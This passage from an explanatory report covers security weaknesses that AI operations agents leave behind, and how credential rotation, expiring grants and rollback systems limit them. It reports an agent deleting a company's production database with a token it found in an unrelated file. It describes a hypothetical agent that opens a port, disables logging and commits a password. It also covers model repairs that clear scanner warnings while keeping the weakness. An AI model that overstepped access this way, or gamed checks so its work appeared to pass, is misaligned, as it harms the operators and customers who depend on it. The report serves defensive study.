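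An administrator can end this sooner with an explicit denial. AWS provides a command that attaches a policy called `AWSRevokeOlderSessions` to the role, which blocks sessions that began before the revocation. The administrator needs permission to edit the role's policies. For roles that come from IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees, the administrator has to revoke the session in that service instead.

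The denial affects legitimate users too. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that everyone with a current session loses access to all AWS actions and resources and may lose unsaved work. Every program that uses the role, on every server, could fail until it gets new credentials. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* suggests denying all of a role's sessions when an administrator is worried about suspicious access, such as from another AWS account. For the backup job, denying all sessions seems worthwhile if there is any sign that an outsider reached the server. Otherwise, an operator might reasonably let one-hour credentials expire.

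The intruder also has to be off the server before credentials are revoked, because a program running there can request new credentials, and revocation blocks only the old ones.

### Why rotation comes before rewriting history

For a password found in a repository, GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends revoking or rotating it before trying to delete it. The old password then no longer gives anyone access, and GitHub notes that this may be enough to solve the problem.

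Rewriting the history is slow because the operator has to coordinate with everyone who has cloned the repository. Suppose the operator needs 10 minutes to change the database password and two days to get all eight colleagues to replace their clones. If the operator rewrites the history first, the password stays valid for two days. Changing the password first cuts that to 10 minutes, after which the old password in the clones no longer works.

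The rewrite may also miss copies. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, a page in a community handbook for researchers, quotes GitHub's list of places where a commit may survive. These include clones, forks, pull requests that refer to the commit, and cached pages on GitHub, which someone can open with the commit's identifier. Even deleting the whole repository doesn't solve this. On a public repository, a force push can draw attention to the secret, as Brizinov's scan showed.

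Rewriting the repository's history still makes sense for information that nobody can rotate, such as customers' home addresses. For a password that no longer works, it mainly tidies the repository and reduces repeated warnings from the secret scanner.

Rotation can itself cause an outage. If four other programs use the same database password, they will fail when it changes. To avoid this, the operator can create a second database account with a new password, move the programs to it one at a time, and then disable the old account. The old password keeps working during the move, so this method suits a leak inside a small team better than a leak to the public. If there is evidence that an outsider has used the password, the operator should disable it at once and repair the programs afterwards.

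The agent's script also needs fixing so that it reads the new password from the environment variable. Otherwise somebody may find the backup broken the next morning and paste the new password into the same line.

### When other programs depend on the loose setting

An operator who narrows the storage policy within an hour can be fairly sure that only the backup job uses it. After a few months, this is much less certain. Suppose a colleague writes a monthly sales report that runs on the backup server and reads files from a different bucket. The agent's policy allows this, so the report works the first time and the colleague never has to request permission. If an administrator later restores the policy from before the agent's repair, the report fails at the end of the month. By then, people may not connect the failure to the policy change, and whoever fixes the report could easily put the wildcard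 back.

*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) calls it a common but risky workaround to grant every storage action and narrow the policy afterwards. It also mentions earlier research by D'Antoni and others on using access logs to narrow AWS policies automatically.

An administrator can do much the same by hand. They first turn on data access logging for the buckets, if it is off, and wait long enough for every regular job to run, which is at least 31 days if one is monthly. The log will then show which actions the role used on which buckets. In this case, it would show the backup writing to one folder and the report reading from another bucket. The administrator can then give the report its own role with read access to that bucket and return the backup job to its narrow policy.

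Waiting a month with the full wildcard in place would be an unnecessary risk. Neither program should need to delete anything or change bucket policies, so an explicit denial can block both actions from the first day. If something does break, the administrator can remove the denial without reconstructing the old policy.

Access records miss important uses that may happen only once in several years, such as restoring files after a disaster. They also include any use by an intruder. A tool that turned everything in the log into permissions would authorize the intruder's access, so someone should confirm that each use has a legitimate owner. After narrowing the policy, the administrator should watch for refused requests for another month, because a refusal may be the first sign of a job missing from the log.

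### Repairs written by language models

A company might ask another agent to fix the weakened settings. Older models often didn't provide a specific fix. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review infrastructure files from GitHub. GPT-4o gave an explicit code fix in 15% of cases and Gemini in 5%, and both mostly offered general advice. Today's agents can edit the files themselves, so the main question is whether their edits remove the weakness.

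A scanner can give the wrong answer to that question. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid and colleagues gave three models Terraform files, each with one warning from Checkov, a widely used scanner, and asked for a small patch that addressed only that warning. They evaluated 96 repairs per model, 68 to real projects and 28 to files with a deliberately planted fault. They reran the scanner, checked that Terraform accepted the file, and then compared Terraform's plan (a preview of the changes it would make) with the plan for the original file. Human reviewers examined the repairs that reached this comparison.

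Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cleared the original warning in 80 of its 96 repairs (83.3%), but only 37 repairs reached the reviewers. All 23 repairs of planted faults were sound. Of the 14 repairs to real projects, 3 were sound, 1 left the warning in place, and 10 cleared the warning but kept the weakness. GPT-4o had 9 repairs of this last kind out of 14, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 8. Alsaid and colleagues call these repairs "deceptive fixes", although they found no evidence that any model was trying to deceive.

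In one of these cases, the original policy allowed every storage action on every resource, much like the invented agent's policy. The model split it into two statements, one for a specific resource and one that kept the wildcard. AWS adds permissions together, so the policy still gave unrestricted access to storage.

There are good reasons to distrust the rates. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involve a single rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a check for wildcards in IAM policies. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Checkov, uses a matching number in its own product for a rule that checks for missing network flow logs, according to its *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*. The two products might number their rules differently, or the paper may have misidentified the rule.

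The reviewers also found no deceptive fixes among 31 repairs when the researchers added scaffolding so that Terraform could plan more of the real projects, a result that is hard to reconcile with the high rate. The paper's totals conflict too, since one set of percentages implies that 41 of GPT-4o's repairs and 45 of Claude's reached the comparison, while another table lists 37 for each.

The danger is real, though how often it occurs is unknown. Companies can check for it easily, because Alsaid and colleagues provide a short filter that reads Terraform's plan and counts the policy statements that still cover every resource. They also suspect that the models would do better if the prompt explained what the rule was meant to prevent. Their prompt gave only the rule's name and location, and they haven't tested a fuller one.

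### Feedback from the scanner

A model can also change the wrong setting. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026), the scanner flagged an unencrypted disk, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by turning off the server's public internet address. That looks like a security improvement, but it left the disk unencrypted, and on a public web server it could have taken the site offline. After the scanner flagged the disk again, the model encrypted it on its second attempt.

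Chauhan tested this kind of feedback on 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, all from Checkov's test suite. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) each tried to repair every file using three methods, for 630 runs. The first method used a prompt that only asked the model to fix the security problem. The second used a prompt that named the rule and the affected resource and required a structured answer. The third started with the second prompt and gave the model up to two more attempts, with the scanner's results after each failure. A repair counted as verified if the file was valid, the original warning was gone and no new kinds of warning had appeared.

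The models produced verified repairs for 32% to 50% of the Terraform files in a single attempt, and for 68% to 92% with feedback. Opus fixed 17 files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and one on its third, so almost all the benefit of feedback came from the first round. The Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all of them on the first attempt.

Several of the problem types resemble leftover changes. The table combines all three models' results on Terraform and uses the simple prompt as the single attempt.

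| Problem | Files | Verified after one attempt | Verified with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | 6 | 17% | 94% |
| Access that is too broad | 8 | 46% | 71% |
| Weak network protection | 8 | 33% | 67% |
| Missing logs or monitoring | 6 | 56% | 83% |

Part of the improvement may come from knowing what to fix, because the simple prompt didn't name the problem. But the structured prompt did name it and produced even fewer verified repairs on Terraform. Chauhan suggests that the required format caused errors and that the models focused too narrowly on one resource when the same problem appeared elsewhere in the file.

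All these figures depend on Checkov, the scanner used both to give the model feedback and to check the final repair. A repair that passed the scan but left the weakness in place, like the ones in *TerraProbe*, would count as verified. Repeated attempts could make this more likely, since the model keeps editing until the warning goes away. A company that uses such a loop should check the final version with something other than the scanner that provided the feedback.

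### Testing a policy against a list of requests

*CloudFix* uses a more direct test for access policies. An administrator lists the requests that the policy must allow and those it must deny. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks the policy against the list. If the policy wrongly allows or denies a request, the system identifies the responsible statement and passes it to a language model, which writes a new version of the policy. The cycle repeats up to five times.

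Hall and colleagues collected 282 faulty AWS policies from a help forum and generated artificial lists of requests for them. They compared the full system with a simpler version that didn't tell the model which statements were at fault. The table gives the share of policies that ended up handling every listed request correctly.

| Requests per policy | Simpler version | With faulty statements identified |
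|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

At 50 requests, the full system completely repaired 7 policies and the simpler one repaired none. The tests used only small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, partly so that companies could run them without sending their policies to an outside provider. Current large models could probably handle much longer lists.

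The types of mistake are more informative than the success rates. Some incomplete repairs dropped a rule that explicitly denied access. In worse failures, the model removed a condition that limited access to certain internet addresses, or replaced the intended user with the account's root identity. These mistakes create new weaknesses that an administrator would miss by checking only that the job works again.

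A list for the backup job could be short. The policy must allow the job to write to the nightly folder. It must deny reading customer records, deleting older backups, writing to any other bucket and changing a bucket's policy. The list needs these denials because the agent's wildcard policy from 14:05 would pass any test that contained only the requests the job needs.

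## Why latent exposure outlasts visible damage

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to founder Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. During a routine job in a test environment, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held production data, and Railway's interface carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

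Within 10 minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

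Railway recovered PocketOS's data, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The data apparently came from offsite copies that Railway keeps in case of disasters. Leib (2026) reported on April 30 that PocketOS had its data back, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

In the backup example, the morning after looks like any other, and nobody has a reason to call the cloud provider.

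PocketOS also had a latent exposure, which a person had created. The token was intended for managing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that they existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The broad token worked for its intended purpose, so nobody looked at it until an agent used it to delete the database.

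### What delays a repair

A leak at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, helps separate the causes of delay, since it involved no AI agent. A contractor had been keeping agency passwords and cloud keys in a public GitHub repository, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The contractor had also switched off GitHub's default block on publishing secrets. The repository dated from November 13, 2025. On May 15, 2026, 183 days later, a GitGuardian researcher asked KrebsOnSecurity for help reaching CISA.

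The exposure lasted partly because nothing failed. The contractor seems to have used the repository to copy files between a work laptop and a home computer, and that worked. But GitGuardian had already sent nine automated alerts, so a lack of warning doesn't fully explain it. KrebsOnSecurity reports that CISA ignored the alerts. They may never have reached the agency, since GitGuardian sends automatic alerts to the author of the commit, in this case the contractor.

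GitGuardian sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025, and most of the working secrets it found that year still work. An email is a much weaker signal than a crash because it interrupts people once at most, while a failed service keeps interrupting them until somebody repairs it.

The lack of a clear owner also causes delay. CISA's own review found that its channels for reporting a leak were poorly defined. The researcher emailed the contractor, then tried a platform meant for flaws in other organizations' products, and finally went to a reporter.

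A joint study by GitGuardian and Google comes closer to a test of ownership. The researchers matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), they sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organizations, and fewer than 10% replied. They then went to the certificate authorities, which issue and can revoke these certificates, after which revocations covered every affected key and certificate. The weakness was the same, but the researchers had reached someone whose job was to act on it. The authorities also didn't have to keep the websites running, which may have made revocation easier.

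People also hesitate to change something that works. CISA quickly acknowledged KrebsOnSecurity's warning in mid-May, but the exposed AWS keys kept working for 48 hours after the repository went offline. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the agency was still replacing other secrets more than a week after the first warning. An outside researcher found that a private key with full access to every repository in one of CISA's GitHub organizations still worked on May 20. CISA seems to have disabled it only after KrebsOnSecurity passed on the finding. The agency attributed the delay to the complexity of its systems and their connections with partners.

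GitGuardian thinks companies have the same difficulty. A credential may sit in build systems, container images and several repositories at once, so teams leave it alone to avoid breaking anything. That is plausible, but GitGuardian presents no survey of the teams involved.

At CISA, this hesitation accounts for only a small part of the exposure. If the AWS keys were in the repository from the beginning, the last two days were about 1% of the time they were exposed. If the contractor added them in late April, when the security company Truffle Security says some of the most sensitive secrets went in, those two days were about 10%. For most of the exposure, nobody who could revoke the keys knew about them.

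A new weakness can also resemble older ones. The agent's broad storage policy would be one of many in a typical account, given how many applications already use wildcards. Its committed password might not be the only one either, because GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether teams take longer to fix a weakness when similar ones surround it, so this cause is an inference.

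The delay is probably longer because many teams start with the secrets that a scanner can confirm still work. Scanners have no such test for 46% of the secrets that GitGuardian rates as critical. The database password in the backup example would probably be one of these, because an outside scanner can't reach a database inside the company's network.

Logs can expire before anyone finds the weakened setting. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) cites IBM figures showing that organizations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. A company that took that long and relied only on AWS's 90-day event history would have lost the records of the first 157 days, including the entry showing who made the original change.

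An administrator can still find the open port, but one who can't learn who opened it, or why, has more reason to fear closing it. The IBM average covers breaches, in which an intruder has already done something. A weakness that nobody has used could easily go unnoticed for longer.

### How long weaknesses last

GitGuardian regularly retests secrets it found in earlier years. Of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. During the last of those years, then, the owners disabled about

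(70 − 64) / 70 ≈ 9%

of the secrets that were left. At that pace, it would take more than seven years to get rid of half of the remainder.

A chart on GitGuardian's website shows what share of each year's leaked secrets are still valid. The 2022 figure matches the January 2026 test, so the other figures probably come from the same date.

| Year of leak | Approximate age when tested | Still valid |
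|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up to 1 year | 77% |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 70% |
| 2023 | 2 to 3 years | 66% |
| 2022 | 3 to 4 years | 64% |

If the four groups are comparable, 23% of leaked secrets stop working by the end of the year in which they leak and only another 13% over the next three years, so a secret that nobody fixes early tends to keep working. Nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets still worked when they were as old as the 2023 secrets are now. That is a little higher than the share for the 2023 group, so owners may be getting slightly quicker at fixing leaks.

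These figures cover all developers who publish code on GitHub. People leaked nearly all of the 2022 secrets, because coding agents were not yet in common use. Nobody has measured how long agents' leaks last. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are low-impact, for instance because they give access only to a test system.

Verizon's 2025 breach report gave a median of 94 days to fix secrets found in GitHub repositories, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The median for all the secrets in GitGuardian's data must be much longer, because 64% of them still work after more than three years. The two figures probably differ because Verizon's median includes only secrets that somebody eventually fixed, which would make it the typical delay when a repair happens at all. It is also based on a small sample of 141, as GitGuardian points out.

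The best recent figures on cloud settings come from Verizon's 2026 report, as summarized in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They cover the cloud accounts of companies that an organization depends on, such as its suppliers.

| Weakness | Time to repair |
|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before |
| Missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Typically within a month, but only 23% of the companies fixed every case |
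| Weak passwords and wrong permissions | Close to eight months for half of them |

The permission problems took more than five times as long to fix as the software vulnerabilities, although neither causes a visible fault. One difference is that someone outside the company has usually already described a known vulnerability under a public identifier and prepared a patch, while an overly broad policy has no identifier or patch. But suppliers may be slower than average, and the figures don't separate changes made by agents from those made by people.

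### How soon someone tries them

The eight months matter because attackers find secrets on public GitHub much faster than that. In Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), a software company put working AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first outsider used a key after 6 minutes, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes.

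Outsiders used the keys 139 times. A single operation made 126 of those requests, only to check that the keys still worked. Of the 139 uses, 38 came after the repository was private again, so the operation had kept copies of the keys. Only one visitor went further and listed the account's servers and databases. Codatus stood to gain from an alarming result because it was about to launch a product that warns customers when a repository becomes public. Even so, its description of what the visitors did is fairly restrained.

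How soon someone tries an exposed key depends heavily on where it was left. SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks, describes a similar experiment in which someone tried AWS keys within minutes of their being posted on GitHub, while keys left elsewhere went untried for days. Attackers can watch GitHub's live feed of changes to public code, but a company's internal repository has no such feed.

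Once attackers have a way in, they can take control within seconds or minutes. On May 23, 2026, a bot guessed the root password of a decoy server over SSH and added its own key within 22 seconds of connecting, SANS Internet Storm Center reports. In November 2025, the security company Sysdig observed an intruder use credentials from a public storage bucket to take full control of a company's cloud account in eight minutes, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. Both times are measured from the break-in, so they don't include how long the weak password or the credentials had already been there.

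### Working out the risk

The probability that a weakness is exploited can be estimated from how long it stays exposed. Suppose usable attempts on a weakness arrive independently at a constant average rate of r per day. A usable attempt is one that would succeed, so a guessed password doesn't count on a server that accepts only keys.

Divide T days into n short intervals. The chance of no usable attempt in one interval is about 1 − rT/n, and the chance of none in all of them is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). The chance of at least one usable attempt is therefore

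P = 1 − exp(−rT).

The next table uses r = 0.01, or one usable attempt every 100 days on average. The rate is only an illustration.

| Time open | Chance of at least one usable attempt |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% |
| 30 days | 26% |
| 94 days | 61% |
| 180 days | 83% |
| 240 days | 91% |

A team that closes the weakness in two days instead of 180 faces about one-fortieth of the risk, even though the weakness is just as serious while it is open.

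Real rates vary widely between the five changes in the backup example. Attackers can find and try an AWS key on public GitHub within minutes. The example agent's password is in a private repository, so an attacker would have to get into the repository and then reach the database. Only someone who can act as the backup job's role can exploit the storage policy. Many people may try to connect to port 22, but hardly any of those attempts could succeed as long as the server accepts only keys and nobody has stolen one.

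This variety makes an average rate misleading. Imagine that half of a company's weaknesses have a rate of 0.02 and the other half are out of everyone's reach, with a rate of zero. The average is still 0.01, but the chance that a randomly chosen weakness attracts a usable attempt in 180 days is

0.5 × (1 − exp(−0.02 × 180)) ≈ 49%,

well below the 83% in the table.

Rates also change over time, as Codatus's experiment shows on a small scale. Of the keys that stayed public for at least six minutes, outsiders would have tried about 53% in the first six minutes if they had visited at a steady rate of one visit every eight minutes. They tried none in that time, probably because their programs take a few minutes to pick up a new repository. The visits then came in a cluster.

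An open port can follow the opposite pattern, with months of very little risk and then a sudden jump. If the rate varies, rT in the formula becomes the sum of the daily rates. Suppose a port has a rate of 0.0005 for 170 days, which gives about an 8% chance of a usable attempt in that time. Then someone publishes a flaw in the program behind the port, and the rate rises to 0.2 a day. Ten days later the sum is 0.085 + 2 = 2.085, and the total chance has reached 88%. The administrator could have learned very little about the risk in those ten days from the quiet months before them.

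### When the deletion lasts longer

Some latent exposure ends quickly. Meta closed its March 2026 exposure in about two hours. In Codatus's experiment, GitHub's scanner recognized the keys and reported them to AWS, which automatically blocked their most dangerous permissions 4.5 to 9 hours after each repository became public, even when the keys had been public for only 60 seconds. This worked because the scanner was built to detect such keys and reported them to a company that could restrict them. No provider watches for internal database passwords in the same way.

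Much latent exposure also does no harm. In Codatus's experiment, nearly all of the outsiders' requests only checked that the keys worked, although an attacker could sell or use a working key later. According to ASIS International, CISA concluded from its logs that the leaked credentials "were not used outside of CISA's environment" and that no customer or mission data was exposed. But Philippe Caturegli, an outside security consultant, had told KrebsOnSecurity that he tested the AWS keys and they opened three accounts, which seems to contradict the claim that the credentials were not used. CISA may have meant that nobody used them maliciously, which it could hardly have argued without detailed logs.

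Deleted data can be gone for good. PocketOS recovered its records because Railway had copies that Crane didn't know Railway could restore. Without them, PocketOS would have lost three months of reservations and customer accounts, apart from what Crane could piece together from payments and emails. Railway now holds API deletions for 48 hours so customers can undo them. For a company without any backup, a nine-second deletion could easily do more lasting harm than a port that stays open for a year without anyone using it.

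Latent exposure outlasts visible damage in that people usually take longer to start repairing it. This doesn't mean it does more harm, and some exposures are closed within hours while some deletions are permanent. For operations agents, the claim is still an inference, because the evidence of long repair times comes from weaknesses left mostly by people, and nobody has yet tracked how long agents' leftover changes last.

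## Access that expires and changes that can be rolled back when the agent stops

Many leaked secrets keep working for years because nobody disables them. The port in the backup example likewise stays open until a person closes it. If the agent had set the port to close after 30 minutes, it would have closed even if the agent was stopped and nobody was watching.

### Grants with an end time

An expiring grant is access that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. On AWS, a policy can include a condition on the current time. With this addition, the agent's 14:05 storage policy would have lasted half an hour:

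```
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-05T14:35:00Z"}
}
```

AWS checks the condition on every request, so the backup job loses the access at 14:35. The policy stays attached to the role but no longer allows anything.

SSH keys can expire too. In OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, a line in `authorized_keys` can include an `expiry-time`, after which the server refuses the key. A short-lived SSH certificate needs no such line. The company runs a certificate authority, a program that signs a user's public key together with an account name and an end time. Each server keeps only the authority's public key and checks the signature and the time at login. However, an agent with root access could still add an ordinary key if the server also accepts those.

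A leased secret is a password or token that a secret store issues for a limited time. HashiCorp's Vault, for example, can create a separate database account for each request and delete it when the lease ends. If an agent commits a leased password to a repository, all copies in clones and transcripts stop working when the lease ends, including any nobody knows about.

An end time is more reliable when the system checks it at each use. AWS's time condition works even if every other program has crashed. But AWS's firewall rules have no end time, so a scheduled job has to delete them, and the port stays open if that job fails. PostgreSQL can store an end time with a password and reject the password after that time, which helps if Vault can't reach the database to delete the account.

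The agent's own credentials can expire in the same way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes giving each session of Cowork, the company's agent for office work, a token with reduced permissions that the company can revoke without affecting the user's own login. But changes made with the token can outlast it, as with AWS's temporary credentials, so any policy changed with it needs its own end time.

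### Leases that the agent can't extend

An agent with an administrator's credentials could leave out the end time. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that a separate program, the issuer, grant and revoke all permissions. The agent starts with a small set and can lease more within its owner's limits. Some actions and combinations are forbidden outright.

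More powerful permissions get shorter leases. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, and the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so a read permission can last an hour, a write permission 20 minutes and an administrator's permission less than 7 minutes.

Each leased permission also uses up a budget, at a rate of at least its weight per minute. Over any period,

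total weight × time held ≤ starting budget + refill + extra budget the owner approves.

With the paper's starting budget of 600 and a refill of 5 per minute, the limit for an hour without extra approvals is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. That is enough to hold two administrator permissions for 50 minutes each. The real total would be lower, because repeated requests use up more of the budget.

In a simulated attack, malicious instructions made an agent request access to one private repository per minute. It obtained eight and held each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget ran out. A separate rule against combining private data with public posting stopped it from publishing the repositories' contents. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, since a leak can take seconds.

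The proposal is untested, and its guarantees hold only if the agent has no way around the issuer, such as a forgotten key in a configuration file. Revoking a permission also takes some time. The main gap for leftover changes is that when an agent has a seven-minute lease on editing policies, the policies it writes don't expire with the lease. The paper recommends forbidding actions whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval for each use. That would be sensible for permanent grants too.

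### Changes that revert unless someone confirms them

Network engineers can lock themselves out of a distant router with one bad setting. To guard against this, Junos, the operating system on Juniper's routers, has a `commit confirmed` command that applies the new configuration and starts a timer. If nobody confirms the change before the timer runs out, the router restores the previous configuration. The default is 600 seconds, according to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. The timer runs on the router, so it still works if the engineer's connection drops or the program that made the change stops running. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* describes a similar feature with a default of 300 seconds.

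On Linux, `iptables-apply` can roll back changes to a server's firewall. According to Arch Linux's *iptables-apply* manual page, the tool applies new rules and asks the user whether they are okay. If the rules have cut the connection, the user can't answer, and the script restores the old rules after a timeout. The script has to be running to restore them, so a forced kill of the agent and everything it started would presumably leave the new rules in place. A company using the tool with agents should run it as a separate service.

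These tools protect against losing access, but an agent's open port gives too much access. The agent would find that its connection works and confirm the change. To prevent leftover changes, someone else has to check whether the port is still needed and the rule is narrow enough before confirming. According to Juniper Networks, an ordinary commit on Junos counts as confirmation. A colleague who commits an unrelated change within the ten minutes could therefore accidentally make the agent's change permanent.

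People also forget to confirm changes they want. One engineer on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, has the router undo each change unless it is confirmed within five minutes, and sets a kitchen timer to beep after three. Without the timer, the engineer writes, "I *will* forget". Losing a wanted change this way is annoying, but someone will notice, which may not happen when an unwanted change stays in place.

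### The backup example with a 30-minute expiry

Suppose every permission, firewall rule and SSH key that the hypothetical agent adds expires after 30 minutes, and the agent can't prevent this. The operator stops the agent at 14:22 and does nothing else.

| Change | Does it close by itself? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Storage policy | Yes, at 14:35 | Changes someone made with it, such as adding an outside account to a bucket |
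| Open port | Yes, at 14:39 | Connections that were already open |
| SSH key | Yes, at 14:41 | Sessions that were already open |
| Logging off | No | A growing gap in the records |
| Password in script | No, unless it was a leased password | Every copy of the password |

Three of the five weaknesses close without anyone acting. If the operator would otherwise have found the port at 09:00 the next morning, the expiry cuts its exposure from 18 hours and 51 minutes to 30 minutes, about one thirty-eighth as long. If usable attempts come at a low and steady rate, the risk falls by about the same factor.

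Logging stays off because turning it off didn't grant anyone access. The company could make that setting temporary too, so that logging comes back at 14:46. But the entries for the previous half hour would still be missing, and the log could soon fill the disk.

The next backup will also fail, because the policy it relied on has expired. This is inconvenient, but it exposes the weakness and gives somebody a reason to fix it, ideally with the narrow policy. However, if nobody monitors the backups, the company may go weeks without one. A hurried engineer might also schedule a job that renews the wildcard policy every 30 minutes, making it permanent in practice. To avoid both problems, the agent could request the narrow permanent policy while the temporary one still works.

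### Rolling back to a snapshot with Planarian

Access can be set to expire, but undoing a change to a file or database record requires restoring its earlier contents. *Planarian* is a system that runs agents and can return to a saved point. It keeps the agent's files and programs in a sandbox and sends supported requests to outside services through a proxy, an intermediary program that records how to reverse each request.

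To save a checkpoint, Planarian waits for current commands to finish and freezes the sandbox. It then copies the changed memory and files and records how many outside requests the agent has made. To roll back, it undoes the requests made after the checkpoint in reverse order and then restores the sandbox.

If the agent deletes 40 records from a database, for example, the proxy saves them as part of the same transaction, and a rollback restores them. The proxy rejects any request it can't reverse. The agent's conversation isn't rolled back, so the agent still has a record of what it tried.

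In replays of recorded sessions, saving and restoring added only about 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. Making full copies of the sandbox added 20% on the administration tasks. The paper's most striking result is a 15-fold improvement in task quality, in a Mario game where the agent could return to an earlier point after dying.

Planarian would help only partly in the backup example. The prototype's proxy handles only database changes, so it couldn't reverse the storage policy or the firewall rule. An agent that ran AWS's command-line tool from its shell might bypass the proxy. Planarian could remove the SSH key and restore the logging setting if the server were its sandbox, but on a company's live server, restoring the whole disk to 14:00 would delete anything customers had saved there since.

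The user, the agent or the program that runs the agent also has to start the rollback. For stopping the agent to be enough to undo its changes, that program would have to roll them back automatically unless a person chose to keep them. *Planarian* doesn't test this.

### Undoing failed repairs with STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repairs cloud applications and undoes repairs that make things worse. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. STRATUS then compares the application's condition before and after, using the score

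severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × lost capacity,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the score has gone up, or the whole system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

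The researchers tested how much the undo step matters on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. This suggests cleaning up can make agents more effective as well as safer, though 13 problems is a small sample and newer models may need fewer attempts. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in 8 cases it relied on a quirk that made the faults disappear after a restart.

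The severity score does not measure latent exposure. Suppose the failed backup raises one alert and all the weights are 1, so the score before the repair is 1. After the agent attaches the wildcard policy and opens the port, the backup runs and the score falls to 0. STRATUS would keep both changes, just as it would keep the narrow policy.

A company could count new security weaknesses in the score. With a weight of 1 each, the wildcard policy and the open port would raise it to 2, and STRATUS would undo them. But if the backup alert had a weight of 5, the score would fall from 5 to 2 and the changes would stay. A separate rule to undo any repair that creates a new weakness would be safer. Chen and colleagues don't test either approach.

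The undo agent works through a list of past actions without deciding anything, so the task doesn't need a language model. In principle, another program could do it after a forced kill. The list and the credentials would have to be stored somewhere that survives the kill, which the paper doesn't test either.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, rates the evidence for STRATUS as benchmark-level. Several companies report using other operations agents in production, but according to the review, every report comes from the company that built the agent and nobody has independently replicated the results.

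### What a rollback can't restore

A company can roll back only changes to systems it controls. Rubrik, a data security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that reverses agents' changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Its general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake*, 2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. If the agent in the invented example had emailed the database password to a supplier, restoring a snapshot would not recall the email.

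A rollback also cannot remove the copies of the password on colleagues' computers or recreate missing log entries. Restoring the repository may make the leak harder to notice, because the current files no longer contain the password even though it still works. Restoring the server's disk can destroy evidence, including any record of an intruder who logged in after the snapshot.

Rolling back the agent's changes is harder when other people have made changes since. Suppose a colleague adds a firewall rule for a monitoring service at 14:30, and at 15:00 the operator restores the list of rules saved at 14:00. This closes the port the agent opened, but it also removes the colleague's rule. Deleting only the agent's rule would avoid this.

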